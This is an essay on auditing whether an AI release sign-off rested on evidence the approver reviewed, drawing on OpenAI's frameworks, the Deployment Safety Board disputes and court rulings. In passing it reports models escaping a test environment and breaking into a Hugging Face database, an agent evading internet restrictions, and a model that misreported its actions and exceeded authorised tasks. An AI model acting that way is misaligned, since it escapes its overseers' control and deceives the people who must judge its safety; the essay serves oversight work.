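# Auditing whether an AI deployment sign-off rested on evidence the approver reviewed

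## How AI releases are approved and what an audit of the approval asks

Companies that build large AI systems test them before release, and then an approver, who may be a person or a committee, decides whether to release the system. The recorded decision is called the sign-off. Each test is an evaluation, which measures what the system can do, what it tends to do, or how well safeguards stop it. Specialists usually run the evaluations and report the results to the approver, who signs on the basis of that report. In a later audit of the sign-off, somebody who took no part in the decision examines the records and interviews the people involved to try to establish whether the approver relied on the evidence or only signed after it was produced. Much of the technique comes from financial auditing, where auditors have long had to check whether a manager who signed a report had also examined it.

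OpenAI's decision on Astra, a model it was preparing to release in the summer of 2026, shows the usual order of events. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of its two danger levels. Staff then ran more evaluations. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that it believed Astra met the threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

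OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) governs what happens between a test result like that and a release. It covers capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Staff decide in advance which scores would count as a warning, then run automated tests on the model. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders from several functions. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, assessments by outside evaluators, or attempts by experts to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also receives a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, how well it works, and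 what risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes other conditions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has designated, receives the recommendation and makes the decision.

An auditor learns from this which documents should exist for Astra, but no written procedure can show whether the person who signed had read them.

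### The auditor's vocabulary

The evidence packet is the set of reports, data and summaries that staff give the approver for one decision. It is different from the system card, a public document issued around the time of release that reports the model's results on capability and safety evaluations. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes, and staff may finish a system card after the decision it describes. Even a long and candid system card is therefore poor evidence of what the approver was given.

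A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power have long used them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September 2026, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for those industries. An auditor at OpenAI in late 2026 should therefore expect reports that contain pieces of the argument, not a finished safety case. An approver who receives only results has to build the argument alone before looking for its weak step.

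The remaining terms come from auditing. A control is a step that an organisation builds into its work to prevent or catch errors, such as requiring a second signature on large payments. (AI researchers also use "control" to mean restraining a model, and security engineers use it for things like encryption; the auditor's sense is wider.) A management review control is one in which a manager examines information and acts on anything wrong with it. A sign-off on safety evidence is meant to be this kind of control.

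Such a control has design effectiveness if it would work when competent people with authority carried it out as written, and operating effectiveness if they did carry it out that way. A rule that an executive must approve every release, without specifying what the executive must review, fails on design even if the executive has signed every time. A rule that requires two days with the full reports and written questions to the testers may be well designed, but it fails on operation if people skip those steps when they are in a hurry. Auditors normally assess design before operation, because showing that people followed a rule is of little use if the rule would not work.

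### Who recommends, who decides and who oversees

Under Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. "Leadership" means the chief executive or a designated person. Leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", in OpenAI's word. The board committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership, and the board may reverse a decision.

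The advantages of this arrangement are that one identifiable person, rather than a committee, is accountable for the decision, and a release does not stall because a meeting failed to happen. But the advisory group, which examines the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, does not make the decision. It sends leadership a recommendation with the risks and the reasons. Nothing in the framework requires leadership to receive the reports themselves, so the person who decides may have only the group's summary.

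OpenAI commits to documenting the reports made to the advisory group and the group's decision and reasoning. It makes no similar commitment to record what the chief executive or the designated person read. An auditor could expect to find the advisory group's records on file, but would have to reconstruct what either of those two people read.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its section on responsibility is of limited use to an auditor because it assigns responsibility to legal entities and refers the reader back to Appendix B for the governance of deployment. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with the Californian law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for the EU code of practice, and its directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI also commits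 to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. An auditor can ask for this document by name and compare its date with the date of the sign-off.

An auditor can't assume that OpenAI's chart applies to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Amazon. The paperwork may be similar, since OpenAI notes that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also lists an intention to set up internal and external oversight among the common elements. But METR adds that each policy is unique, and an intention to have oversight doesn't specify who recommends a release, whether one executive or a committee decides, or whether anyone can overturn the decision. The auditor has to take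 those facts from each company's own policy, in the version in force on the day of the sign-off.

Even at OpenAI, it takes some work to establish which version of the framework was in force. On 18 August 2026, the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. No rewrite seems to have appeared by early November. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September, it linked to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its announcement of the April 2025 version, and its *Safety* news page lists no new framework among its items from 7 October to 9 November. This evidence is only suggestive, because a company can adopt a rule internally before publishing it, so an auditor would ask for the version history.

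In the April 2025 text, OpenAI commits to halt further development of any model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The text doesn't contain that standard, and its worked examples stop at the lower level, "High". OpenAI's September post on Astra includes a section on the safeguards required for critical capabilities. An auditor of the Astra sign-off would want to know when the company specified the Critical standard and who adopted it, because somebody could have written the standard to fit a model that already existed.

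### Approval for use inside the company

Internal deployment means the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, often before any public release. It can still cause harm outside the company. In July 2026, Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* described two incidents involving unreleased models that OpenAI had reported within a week. In one, models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and content. In the other, a model instructed to keep its benchmark results private got onto the internet and posted them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the danger to a new aeroplane crashing into people on the ground during a test flight.

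OpenAI's rules cover some internal uses of its models but not others. The Preparedness Framework covers any agentic system (one that acts on its own over several steps) that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents for internal use only. A model at the High level in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment, while one at the High level in biology needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment. A model at the Critical level in any category needs safeguards during development, whatever OpenAI plans to do with it. Where coverage is unclear, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The Frontier Governance Framework is narrower. It applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight.

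OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Internal deployment here has the narrower sense of employees using the model for real work. The model is then outside the isolated research environment and can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before that step, staff test the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how easily they can monitor it. Some of these tests replay records of work done with Codex, the company's coding assistant.

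Before public release, the developer runs further evaluations and prepares a system card. For the most capable models, outside testers also examine the model, and staff review the alerts that monitoring raised while employees were using it. This review is useful to an auditor because any alerts from internal use belong in the evidence packet for the public release, and a packet that omits them needs an explanation.

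日本時事新聞 reports only that the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, so an auditor needs a list of the stage decisions that went to the group and the names of the people who made the rest. It is also unclear what counts as internal deployment. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. That looks like research under OpenAI's three-stage scheme, so a sign-off required only for internal deployment would not have applied.

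### Three questions that get different answers

When people ask after a release, and especially after an accident, whether the approval was sound, they tend to combine at least three questions: whether the system was safe, whether the company followed its procedure, and whether the approval rested on evidence that the approver had reviewed.

Suppose a company wants to release a coding assistant that can run commands on customers' machines. Its rules require a safety report, a recommendation from an advisory group, and a vice-president's signature. The vice-president receives the ninety-page report at 4.50 on a Friday afternoon, with the recommendation on top, and signs at 4.56. The assistant then works for a year and harms nobody. The system was safe, as far as a year of use can show, and the company followed its procedure exactly, but the vice-president had reviewed at most a covering page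 before signing.

Suppose instead that the vice-president takes the report home and notices that the testers never tried the assistant with administrator rights. She asks for that test, reads the result, and signs on Wednesday. In March a customer connects the assistant to an unusual set of tools, and the assistant deletes the backups. The approval rested on evidence she had read and questioned, but the system was still unsafe. OpenAI treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model may do, so an approver who reads good results carefully can still be wrong.

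A company can also break its approval procedure even when the approver has reviewed the evidence. For example, the careful vice-president might still do her review, but the advisory group's chair might break company rules by writing the recommendation alone because the group couldn't find a date to meet.

An auditor who judges reviews by their outcomes will therefore condemn some good ones and pass some worthless ones. The six-minute sign-off deserves criticism even after a year without incident, because the same six minutes would have let a dangerous system through. Compliance with the procedure doesn't prove that the evidence was reviewed either. OpenAI's leadership may decide without the advisory group's participation, so a release could in principle satisfy Appendix B even if neither the group nor the person signing had examined the reports for it. Checking signatures would not reveal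 this weakness in the procedure's design.

Approvers in a large company have to rely on delegated review, the technical examination that others carry out on their behalf. The vice-president can fairly say that her experts recommended release and that she would never release anything if she re-examined everything herself. The audit then has to examine the experts' review and her reasons for trusting it. The record should also show that she relied on the experts, since a signature alone shows neither her reliance nor her reasons for it.

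### Owned, could compel, reviewed

Breaking the question about evidence into three conditions helps organise the inquiry. The conditions do not come from a standard, and an auditor should not cite them as if they did.

The approver owned the evaluations if she was answerable for the question they addressed, their scope, and whether they tested the system that the company then released. Without ownership, an approver may read a full report that covers only an earlier version of the model. The approver could compel more if she was able in practice to obtain further tests or the underlying data, and to withhold approval until they arrived. An approver who notices a missing test but cannot delay the launch has no way to act on what she read. The approver reviewed the evidence if she examined it, or a faithful account of it, closely enough that a bad result could have changed her decision.

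The approver must meet all three conditions, but a structure like OpenAI's can divide them among different people. The staff who develop or choose the evaluations shape what is tested. The Safety Advisory Group reads the reports and can ask for deeper tests. The chief executive or a designated person controls the resources and makes the decision. An auditor could therefore find someone who meets each condition without finding any one person who owned the evaluations, could demand more of them, had reviewed the results and gave the approval.

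## Whether the approver owned the evaluations and could demand more

The vice-president who sent her testers back to try the coding assistant with administrator rights took responsibility for what was tested and held up the release until she had the result. Her signature doesn't record either action, so an auditor looks for other evidence of both. Most of it should date from before the sign-off, because an approver can't take charge of a test after it has finished.

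### What it means to own an evaluation

An approver is answerable for the tests, though nobody expects her to run them herself. That duty is too vague to audit directly, so the auditor asks who set the question and scope, who is responsible for the accuracy of the result, and whether the company released the same version that staff tested. There should be a record of each.

A commissioning note records the evaluation's question and scope. It is a page or two long, dated before testing began, and states the decision the evaluation is meant to inform, the harm at issue, the model and tools the testers will use, the result that would count against release, and anything they have agreed to leave out. The approver need not have drafted the note, but she should have accepted it, if only by replying to an email. The auditor then compares the note with the final report and looks for tests that appear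 in only one of them. Testers may have dropped a test for a good reason, such as a broken tool, or because it was going badly. If there is no note, the testers chose the question instead of the approver, though they may have chosen well.

The record should name a person, rather than a team, who is responsible for the evaluation's accuracy. That person confirms in writing that the evaluation ran as specified, lists its known faults, and must tell the approver if an error turns up later. A team can't do this reliably, partly because companies reorganise teams. Goryachev (2026), relaying a Financial Times report of 17 August, wrote that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which evaluated whether the company's models could aid a biological or cyber attack. OpenAI had recruited the team's leader from Anthropic about five months earlier. Senior staff in several teams now carry out the evaluations.

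That account is second-hand, so an auditor would check it against OpenAI's own records. Spreading evaluations across teams is not a failing in itself, since the specialists in each team may know their subject better than a central group did. But OpenAI was then only weeks from releasing Astra. For each Astra evaluation, an auditor would want to know who was responsible for it before and after the reorganisation, and what the first person told the second. Without a handover, leadership could have relied on a result that nobody still working on the subject was responsible for.

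Contractors make ownership harder to establish. Suppose an outside firm runs a cybersecurity evaluation on its own machines. One of its engineers misconfigures the test network, and the model, which should have been isolated, reaches a live website. The developer announces that a partner's misconfiguration caused the incident. That may correctly identify who made the mistake, but someone at the developer should still have been answerable for whether the test was set up properly, because the developer chose the firm, asked for the result and meant to rely on it.

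The mistake also affects the evidence. A model with an unplanned internet connection might look up the answers and score too high. A missing tool might instead make it score too low, which is worse for an approver trying to find out how dangerous the model is. The auditor asks whether the scores stayed in the evidence packet after the incident, and who decided they were still usable. The useful documents are the contract's description of the work, the configuration the firm actually ran, and any check the developer made before testing started. If nobody at the developer ever looked at the configuration, the developer did not know what the scores measured.

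An approver who "owns" outside testers' work could undermine their independence from the developer, which is part of what makes them valuable. If she dictates every test, she will get answers only to questions she has already thought of. But she can set a minimum scope and leave the testers free to go beyond it. She can also be answerable for her decision to rely on their report without having any say in what they write. The auditor should be suspicious if her comments on a draft changed its findings, but much less so if they led to another test.

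### Matching the tested model to the released one

A model's public name is poor proof that the company released what it tested, because developers can update a model without renaming it. A hash of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) is better proof. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file practically always changes the hash. If the test log and the release log show the same hash, the weights are the same.

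Users work with a product that combines the model's weights with standing instructions, tools the model can call, filters on what goes in and out, and limits on how long it can work. A coding assistant that passed its tests without access to a customer's backups is a different system once it has that access, even if the weights haven't changed. An auditor therefore wants a list of all these components and their versions, made once for the test and again for the release. Wherever the lists differ, there should be either a new test or a written explanation, from the evaluation's owner and dated before the sign-off, of why the difference couldn't have changed the result.

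Some differences between the tested model and the released one are deliberate. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it could do without them. The packet then needs a separate test of the safeguards as customers will get them.

Late changes are more troublesome because they are usually improvements, which makes them easy to approve without new tests. For example, staff may notice that the assistant gives up too early on hard tasks, train it a little more, and release the better version on the strength of the old safety results. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up on hard tasks, but behaved more deceptively than the earlier model. An approver who relied on the earlier model's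 deception results would have been misled. The case doesn't prove that fixing the laziness caused the deception, and a small patch may be safer than a new model, but it does show that a model can improve in one respect while getting worse in another.

Even when the versions match exactly, an auditor can miss a flaw that the model picked up from another model. Developers use models to generate training data for other models and to grade their answers. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, one of OpenAI's September 2026 proposals on training is that developers should be able to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, so that they can remove the effects if necessary. An auditor can similarly ask whether any model that helped train the released one later failed its own tests.

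### What an approver needs in order to demand more

An approver who finds a gap in the packet needs four things to close it. She needs access to the underlying data, authority to order further tests, enough time to wait for them, and authority to refuse the release in the meantime. Companies tend to put both kinds of authority in writing but not to guarantee the data access or the time.

The underlying data is mainly transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what the model did in each run. A score of 4 per cent may summarise thousands of them, and it may leave out runs that the testers discarded. The approver may never open a transcript herself, but she or an expert working for her should be able to. The auditor can test this by asking her office to retrieve a particular transcript using only the accounts and permissions it had on the day of the sign-off. If this takes three days and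 a favour from an engineer, she did not have ready access to the data.

It also matters whether anyone could have altered the transcripts. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, in its training proposals, recommended keeping records of agents' actions in write-once storage to make investigations reliable and prevent later edits. The same precaution makes sense for release evaluations, because transcripts that testers can edit are of little use for checking the testers.

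An approver who orders a further test needs people and computing time to run it. An auditor looks for an occasion when the approver asked for something inconvenient and the testers put off other work to do it. If a contractor runs the evaluations, the contract should already provide for extra tests. Otherwise the approver has to negotiate the price and may well give up before reaching an agreement.

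To judge whether the approver had time to demand more evidence, the auditor mainly needs to know when the packet arrived, when the launch date was set, and how long the missing test would have taken. If the packet arrives on Monday, the launch is on Friday, and the test takes ten days, the approver can order the test but can't have the result before the launch. The auditor then also needs to know whether she could have postponed the launch.

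OpenAI commits in its Preparedness Framework not to deploy a model that reaches a High capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. This gives leadership a formal power to refuse deployment, but that power is practical only if a refusal would actually delay or stop the release.

To tell the two apart, an auditor can list the company's releases over the past two years, with the release date planned when testing began and the actual release date. For every delay, the auditor asks who called for it and why. A marketing team that had to rebook a launch event will have emails about it, and these are often better evidence than a safety committee's minutes. The auditor also asks what happened to the people who called for delays. If there were no delays, it could be that nobody was able to delay a release or that nobody needed to. Deciding which is partly a statistical question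 that belongs with the tests of review.

Interviews help here because staff often know whose objections count. A former senior OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a publication on AI, that Aleksander Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". Mądry had led the Preparedness team before OpenAI reassigned him. This is one anonymous person's opinion, and "empowered" could mean several things. An auditor could still ask other staff whose objection would have stopped a release at the time, and treat any mismatch between their answers and the organisation chart as a finding.

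An auditor can also turn public statements into tests. In a post on AI policy, OpenAI writes that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". If the company works this way, some launch dates should have moved because someone lacked confidence in safety.

A chief executive who approves releases can get any data, order any test and move any release date. But she also answers to investors and watches competitors, so she may have stronger reasons than anyone else not to use these powers. The auditor therefore has to look at whether and how she used them.

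### One decider or several vetoes

OpenAI's September proposals would give more than one person the power to refuse, but only in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at tasks. According to IT之家, a company should prepare a safety case before such a run, and several senior managers should review it, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them could veto the run. The research executives responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews.

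The Indian Express noted OpenAI's caveat that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment, so an auditor can't cite them as evidence that anybody could veto a release. If OpenAI adopts them as described, its head of safety could stop a training run but, under the Preparedness Framework, could only advise against releasing the resulting model. It's odd to give a safety executive more power over training a model than over releasing it to millions of people. One explanation is that OpenAI's agents did much of their recent damage before release.

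The case for vetoes is that advice is easy to override under pressure. Before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold, and managers overrode them. The engineers would have kept the shuttle on the ground that day if they had held a veto, but giving the veto to those managers would have made no difference. So it matters who holds the veto and whether that person's career depends on the launch.

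The usual objection to vetoes is that they diffuse responsibility. A single decider knows that she is the one people will question after an accident, but when three people must sign, each can do so believing that the other two have read the documents properly.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a safety case contains a serious flaw, and one attentive reviewer has an even chance of spotting it. Three attentive reviewers working independently would all miss it one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). But if each relaxes because two colleagues are also checking, and the chance of spotting the flaw drops to one in five, all three will miss it 51 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), which is slightly worse than one attentive reviewer alone. Vetoes can also block sound runs. If each reviewer would needlessly block one sound run in ten, three independent reviewers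 would together block about 27 per cent of them, and managers would soon look for ways around the vetoes.

On these numbers, vetoes are worth having only if each reviewer checks as carefully as they would alone. This is more likely if they examine different things. The head of safety might look at whether the model could escape its test environment, while the chief scientist looks at whether the evaluations measure what they are meant to. If all three reviewers read the same two-page summary, the second and third add very little scrutiny.

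OpenAI's proposal addresses part of the objection by making the research executives accountable for the safety case. But it also lets a head or vice-president of research veto the run. If the same person fills both roles, that veto adds little, because she would be blocking her own work. An auditor would count the vetoes held by people who aren't accountable for the run's progress.

### The Deployment Safety Board disputes

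Before OpenAI had its current framework, it shared with Microsoft a Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release. Several disputes about whether the two companies respected the board have since come to light. They are instructive because nearly all of them depend on records that should exist.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes two cases involving the joint board's approval. In winter 2022 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the joint board had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval.

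Hagey drew on insider accounts, so for an auditor these are leads to follow up. If the first is right, the directors took the chief executive's word for something they could have quickly checked in the joint board's minutes. Toner did find out, so the information was available, but she found out late. It is unclear whether the joint board rejected the other two enhancements or had not reviewed them, and whether OpenAI released them anyway. The discrepancy also doesn't establish whether Altman was misleading the directors or was mistaken.

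The India test is more direct evidence of how much power the joint board had. Microsoft, one of the board's two parent companies, evidently had a working copy of GPT-4 and could start a test whether or not the board agreed. On that occasion, at least, the board's approval was a formality. To call the test a breach, an auditor would also need to find the rule then in force and check that it covered limited tests as well as full releases.

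There is sworn testimony about the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman in 2023. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". "Mira" was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, "Jason" was the executive Jason Kwon, and the DSB was the joint board. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records his answers about the memo in October 2025, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman.

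The screenshots in that section of Sutskever's memo were little help in establishing what had happened. He testified that they all came from Murati and that he hadn't spoken to Kwon. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the joint board. At the time he thought he knew whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there, but he later realised he had only heard this from somebody else. He now regarded second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". The directors who received the memo were in much the same position as an approver who gets a summary, since a long document with many exhibits can still rest on one person's account.

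Murati was closer to the events. Futurism's *Under Oath* reported her video deposition, which the court heard at the 2026 trial. She said Altman once told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, judging by the heading in Sutskever's memo and the questions OpenAI's lawyer asked him about "the Turbo matter".

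Murati's answer is good evidence of what Altman told her, because she heard it herself. It is weaker evidence of what the lawyers thought, and a dated email from the legal team would be better. An auditor would also take into account that Murati now runs another AI company and had wider complaints about Altman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports that she accused him in testimony of telling different people opposite things.

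Even if we accept everything she said, we don't know whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the joint board's approval, or whether it eventually got it. An executive could falsely claim an exemption, be found out, and then put the model through the proper review. But the episode does suggest a weakness in the design of the process. If an executive who wants a release can tell a colleague that the lawyers have waived the review, and nobody has to see the waiver, the reviewers can be bypassed without learning that there was anything to review. For every release, an auditor should expect to find either the reviewers' decision or a written exemption sent directly to the reviewers by whoever is entitled to grant it.

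The joint board's approval also may not have meant much. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that Toner described the safety board's methods in her deposition as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. So even if an early approval was properly minuted, an auditor would still have to look at the evaluations behind it.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests had found that the model didn't meet the company's safety and alignment standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet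 the bar" in both areas.

The shelved launch is better evidence of practical power than any clause in a framework. OpenAI had intended to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex. It dropped the launch on the eve of its developer conference, the same day Anthropic released a new model, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. So somebody at OpenAI could stop a release because of bad evaluation results, even at a commercially awkward moment.

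We don't know who decided to stop the release. Jain explained the decision in public, but under the Preparedness Framework, leadership decides. If Altman stopped the release on his own initiative, we learn little from the episode about whether the safety staff could have stopped a release he wanted. An auditor would look for the recommendation he received and check whether he asked for anything more and whether anyone argued for going ahead. Agreement among the press accounts doesn't settle this, because they all rely on the same Wall Street Journal report.

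It's also unclear how fixed the standard for release was. Jain told the Journal that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a "trade-off", which sounds like a judgement about this particular model. Asianet Newsable, however, wrote that the model fell short of the company's deployment thresholds. If OpenAI had written thresholds for deception and for staying within scope, an auditor could ask for them and check whether they predated the results. If it had none, the approver was using her discretion, and another approver with the same results might have released the model.

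The circumstances were also unusual. OpenAI had already paused training of its most advanced models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks. A company in this position might refuse a release it would otherwise have approved, so the refusal, though real, is weak evidence of what OpenAI will do when fewer people are watching.

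Jain said that OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models released to users, which suggests that the bar for use by its own employees is lower. Whether staff could keep using GPT-6.1 Astra internally is a separate decision, and an auditor would ask for a separate sign-off. Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI also plans to train the underlying model further for later GPT-6 models. Whoever approves the next model will need new results on deception and on staying within scope, from tests of the version that OpenAI proposes to release.

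## What counts as having reviewed the evidence

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its test results, so someone with authority had evidently taken notice of them. An approval is harder to interpret, because the approver could have ignored the evidence packet, studied it closely, or done something in between. An auditor has to decide which of these actions count as review before looking for proof that the approver did them.

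### A ladder of engagement

Suppose again that a vice-president has to decide whether to release a coding assistant. She could engage with the packet at any of six levels.

1. Staff sent her the packet. The email or upload leaves a record.
2. She opened it. Many document systems log this, though not if she used a printout.
3. She read it. Notes in the margin are a trace, and so is a question that only somebody who had reached page 60 would ask. Plenty of careful readers leave neither.
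4. She understood it. She knew, for instance, that a failure rate of 4 per cent meant that the assistant deleted the wrong files in one run out of 25. Her questions and explanations are evidence of understanding, but no log can record it.
5. She weighed it. She set the results against the reasons for releasing and took refusal seriously. The best trace is a note in her own words, written before the decision.
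6. It made a difference to the decision. An added condition or a postponed launch shows this, but an approval on good results usually doesn't.

An auditor can usually document the first two rungs and has to infer the rest. The low rungs are more useful for ruling review out than for establishing it. If the packet never reached the approver and nobody told her what was in it, she can't have weighed the evidence. But if she opened the packet, she may still not have read it.

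The approver can also skip a rung, since somebody might explain the results so well that she understands them without reading a page. So reading isn't necessary for review, and it isn't sufficient either, because people can read ninety pages and take in very little. Review has to reach the fifth rung but not the sixth, because the evidence doesn't need to have changed her mind. Good results should leave a sensible release plan as it was.

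### Two senses of "rested on"

People who say that an approval rested on the evidence may mean that the evidence was the approver's actual reason for approving, or that she would have decided differently if the evidence had been different. Usually both are true or neither is, but not always.

Suppose the vice-president signs whatever her deputy recommends and never asks why. The deputy reads all the evidence and would have recommended refusal if the AI assistant had failed its tests. Different evidence would then have changed the decision, but the vice-president signed because her deputy recommended it, not because of the evidence.

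Now suppose she reads the results herself, finds them good, and approves because of them. But the chief executive has promised the assistant to a large customer and would have overruled her if she had refused. Her approval rested on the evidence, even though the company would have released the assistant whatever the results were.

For the people who might get hurt, it matters more whether a bad result would have stopped the release than whether the approver reviewed the evidence herself. They are better protected when a vice-president relies on a careful deputy than when a conscientious vice-president reviews the evidence but can't stop the release by refusing to sign. But if the deputy becomes careless, the vice-president who relies on that work won't notice, and the company still holds her accountable. In the first case, the company could make the deputy the approver or require the vice-president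 to give her own reasons. In the second, it has to give the vice-president's refusal some effect on the release.

An auditor who asks whether the approver would have refused release on different evidence should ask about the result that the commissioning note listed as counting against release. The auditor would learn little from a more extreme example, because almost any approver would refuse to release an assistant that had wiped every machine it touched.

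### Four hard cases

An approver might read all the evidence after deciding. Suppose the vice-president tells the sales team on Monday that the release is going ahead, reads the full packet on Tuesday and signs on Wednesday. She read the packet before formally approving the release, but if she had made up her mind on Monday, the evidence wasn't her reason and could not have changed the outcome, so she hasn't reviewed it in any sense that matters. If she was still willing on Tuesday to call the sales team and cancel, Monday's announcement was only a prediction. The Federal Court of Australia drew a similar distinction in *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019), a case about a cancelled visa. The judges held that a decision-maker may normally start thinking as early as he likes, but must do the thinking before he decides.

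Another approver reads only an accurate two-page summary. Whether this is enough depends on whether she can form her own view from it. She can if it gives the failure rate, the test conditions and the main gap in the testing, but not if it tells her only that the team considers the risk acceptable. Justice Burchett drew a similar distinction in the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman* (1995). He said that a minister with a legal duty to consider a report could have help finding the facts and arguments in it, but couldn't simply rely on other people's assessment of their worth. Justice Kiefel was stricter and thought that a mere summary of the public's submissions would not be enough. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Federal Court of Australia allowed a minister to use accurate and sufficiently full summaries. However, it warned that an argument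 can lose its force when summarized, and that a minister can't ignore staff advice to look at the underlying documents.

On that approach, the approver who read an accurate two-page summary can count as having reviewed the evidence, provided the summary gives results and not just a verdict. She may still miss bad results that the summary left out, but whether she was right to trust it is a separate question.

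A third approver reads no documents and instead questions the evaluators for two hours. She may well learn more than a diligent reader, because she can ask what the evaluators left out and notice when they hesitate. She reviewed the evidence if they told her about the failures as well as the successes and she was prepared to refuse sign-off. But she may hear only what she thinks to ask about and what they volunteer. Unless somebody took notes, an auditor may also find it hard to tell whether she questioned the evaluators or they just reassured her.

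In the last case, each member of a committee reads a different part. One member learns that the assistant sometimes deletes files without asking. Another learns that it has permission to change the backups. Neither is very alarmed. The committee has collectively read everything, but nobody has connected the two facts and weighed the risk a customer actually faces. Dividing the reading is fine if the members report what they found and discuss how the parts fit together before they vote. An Australian appeal court considered a related problem in *Parramatta City Council v Hale* (1982), which *Carrascalao* discusses. A council had voted on a development application although some of its members had not had a reasonable chance to understand late changes to the conditions. The majority held that the council had failed to consider matters the law required it to consider.

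### What American courts have required of a decider

Courts have faced these questions because statutes often give a power to a named official whose staff do most of the work. Their rulings are useful to an auditor because the judges had to determine from documents and testimony whether an official had really considered the material. The rulings concern public officials, however, and don't bind an AI company approving a release.

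In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an order by the Secretary of Agriculture that capped what market agencies at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for buying and selling livestock. The agencies alleged that the Secretary had signed it without hearing or reading any of the evidence, and that he knew only what his department's employees had told him in private. The order contained the words "careful consideration of the entire record". The lower court struck out the allegations, so the agencies had no chance to prove them.

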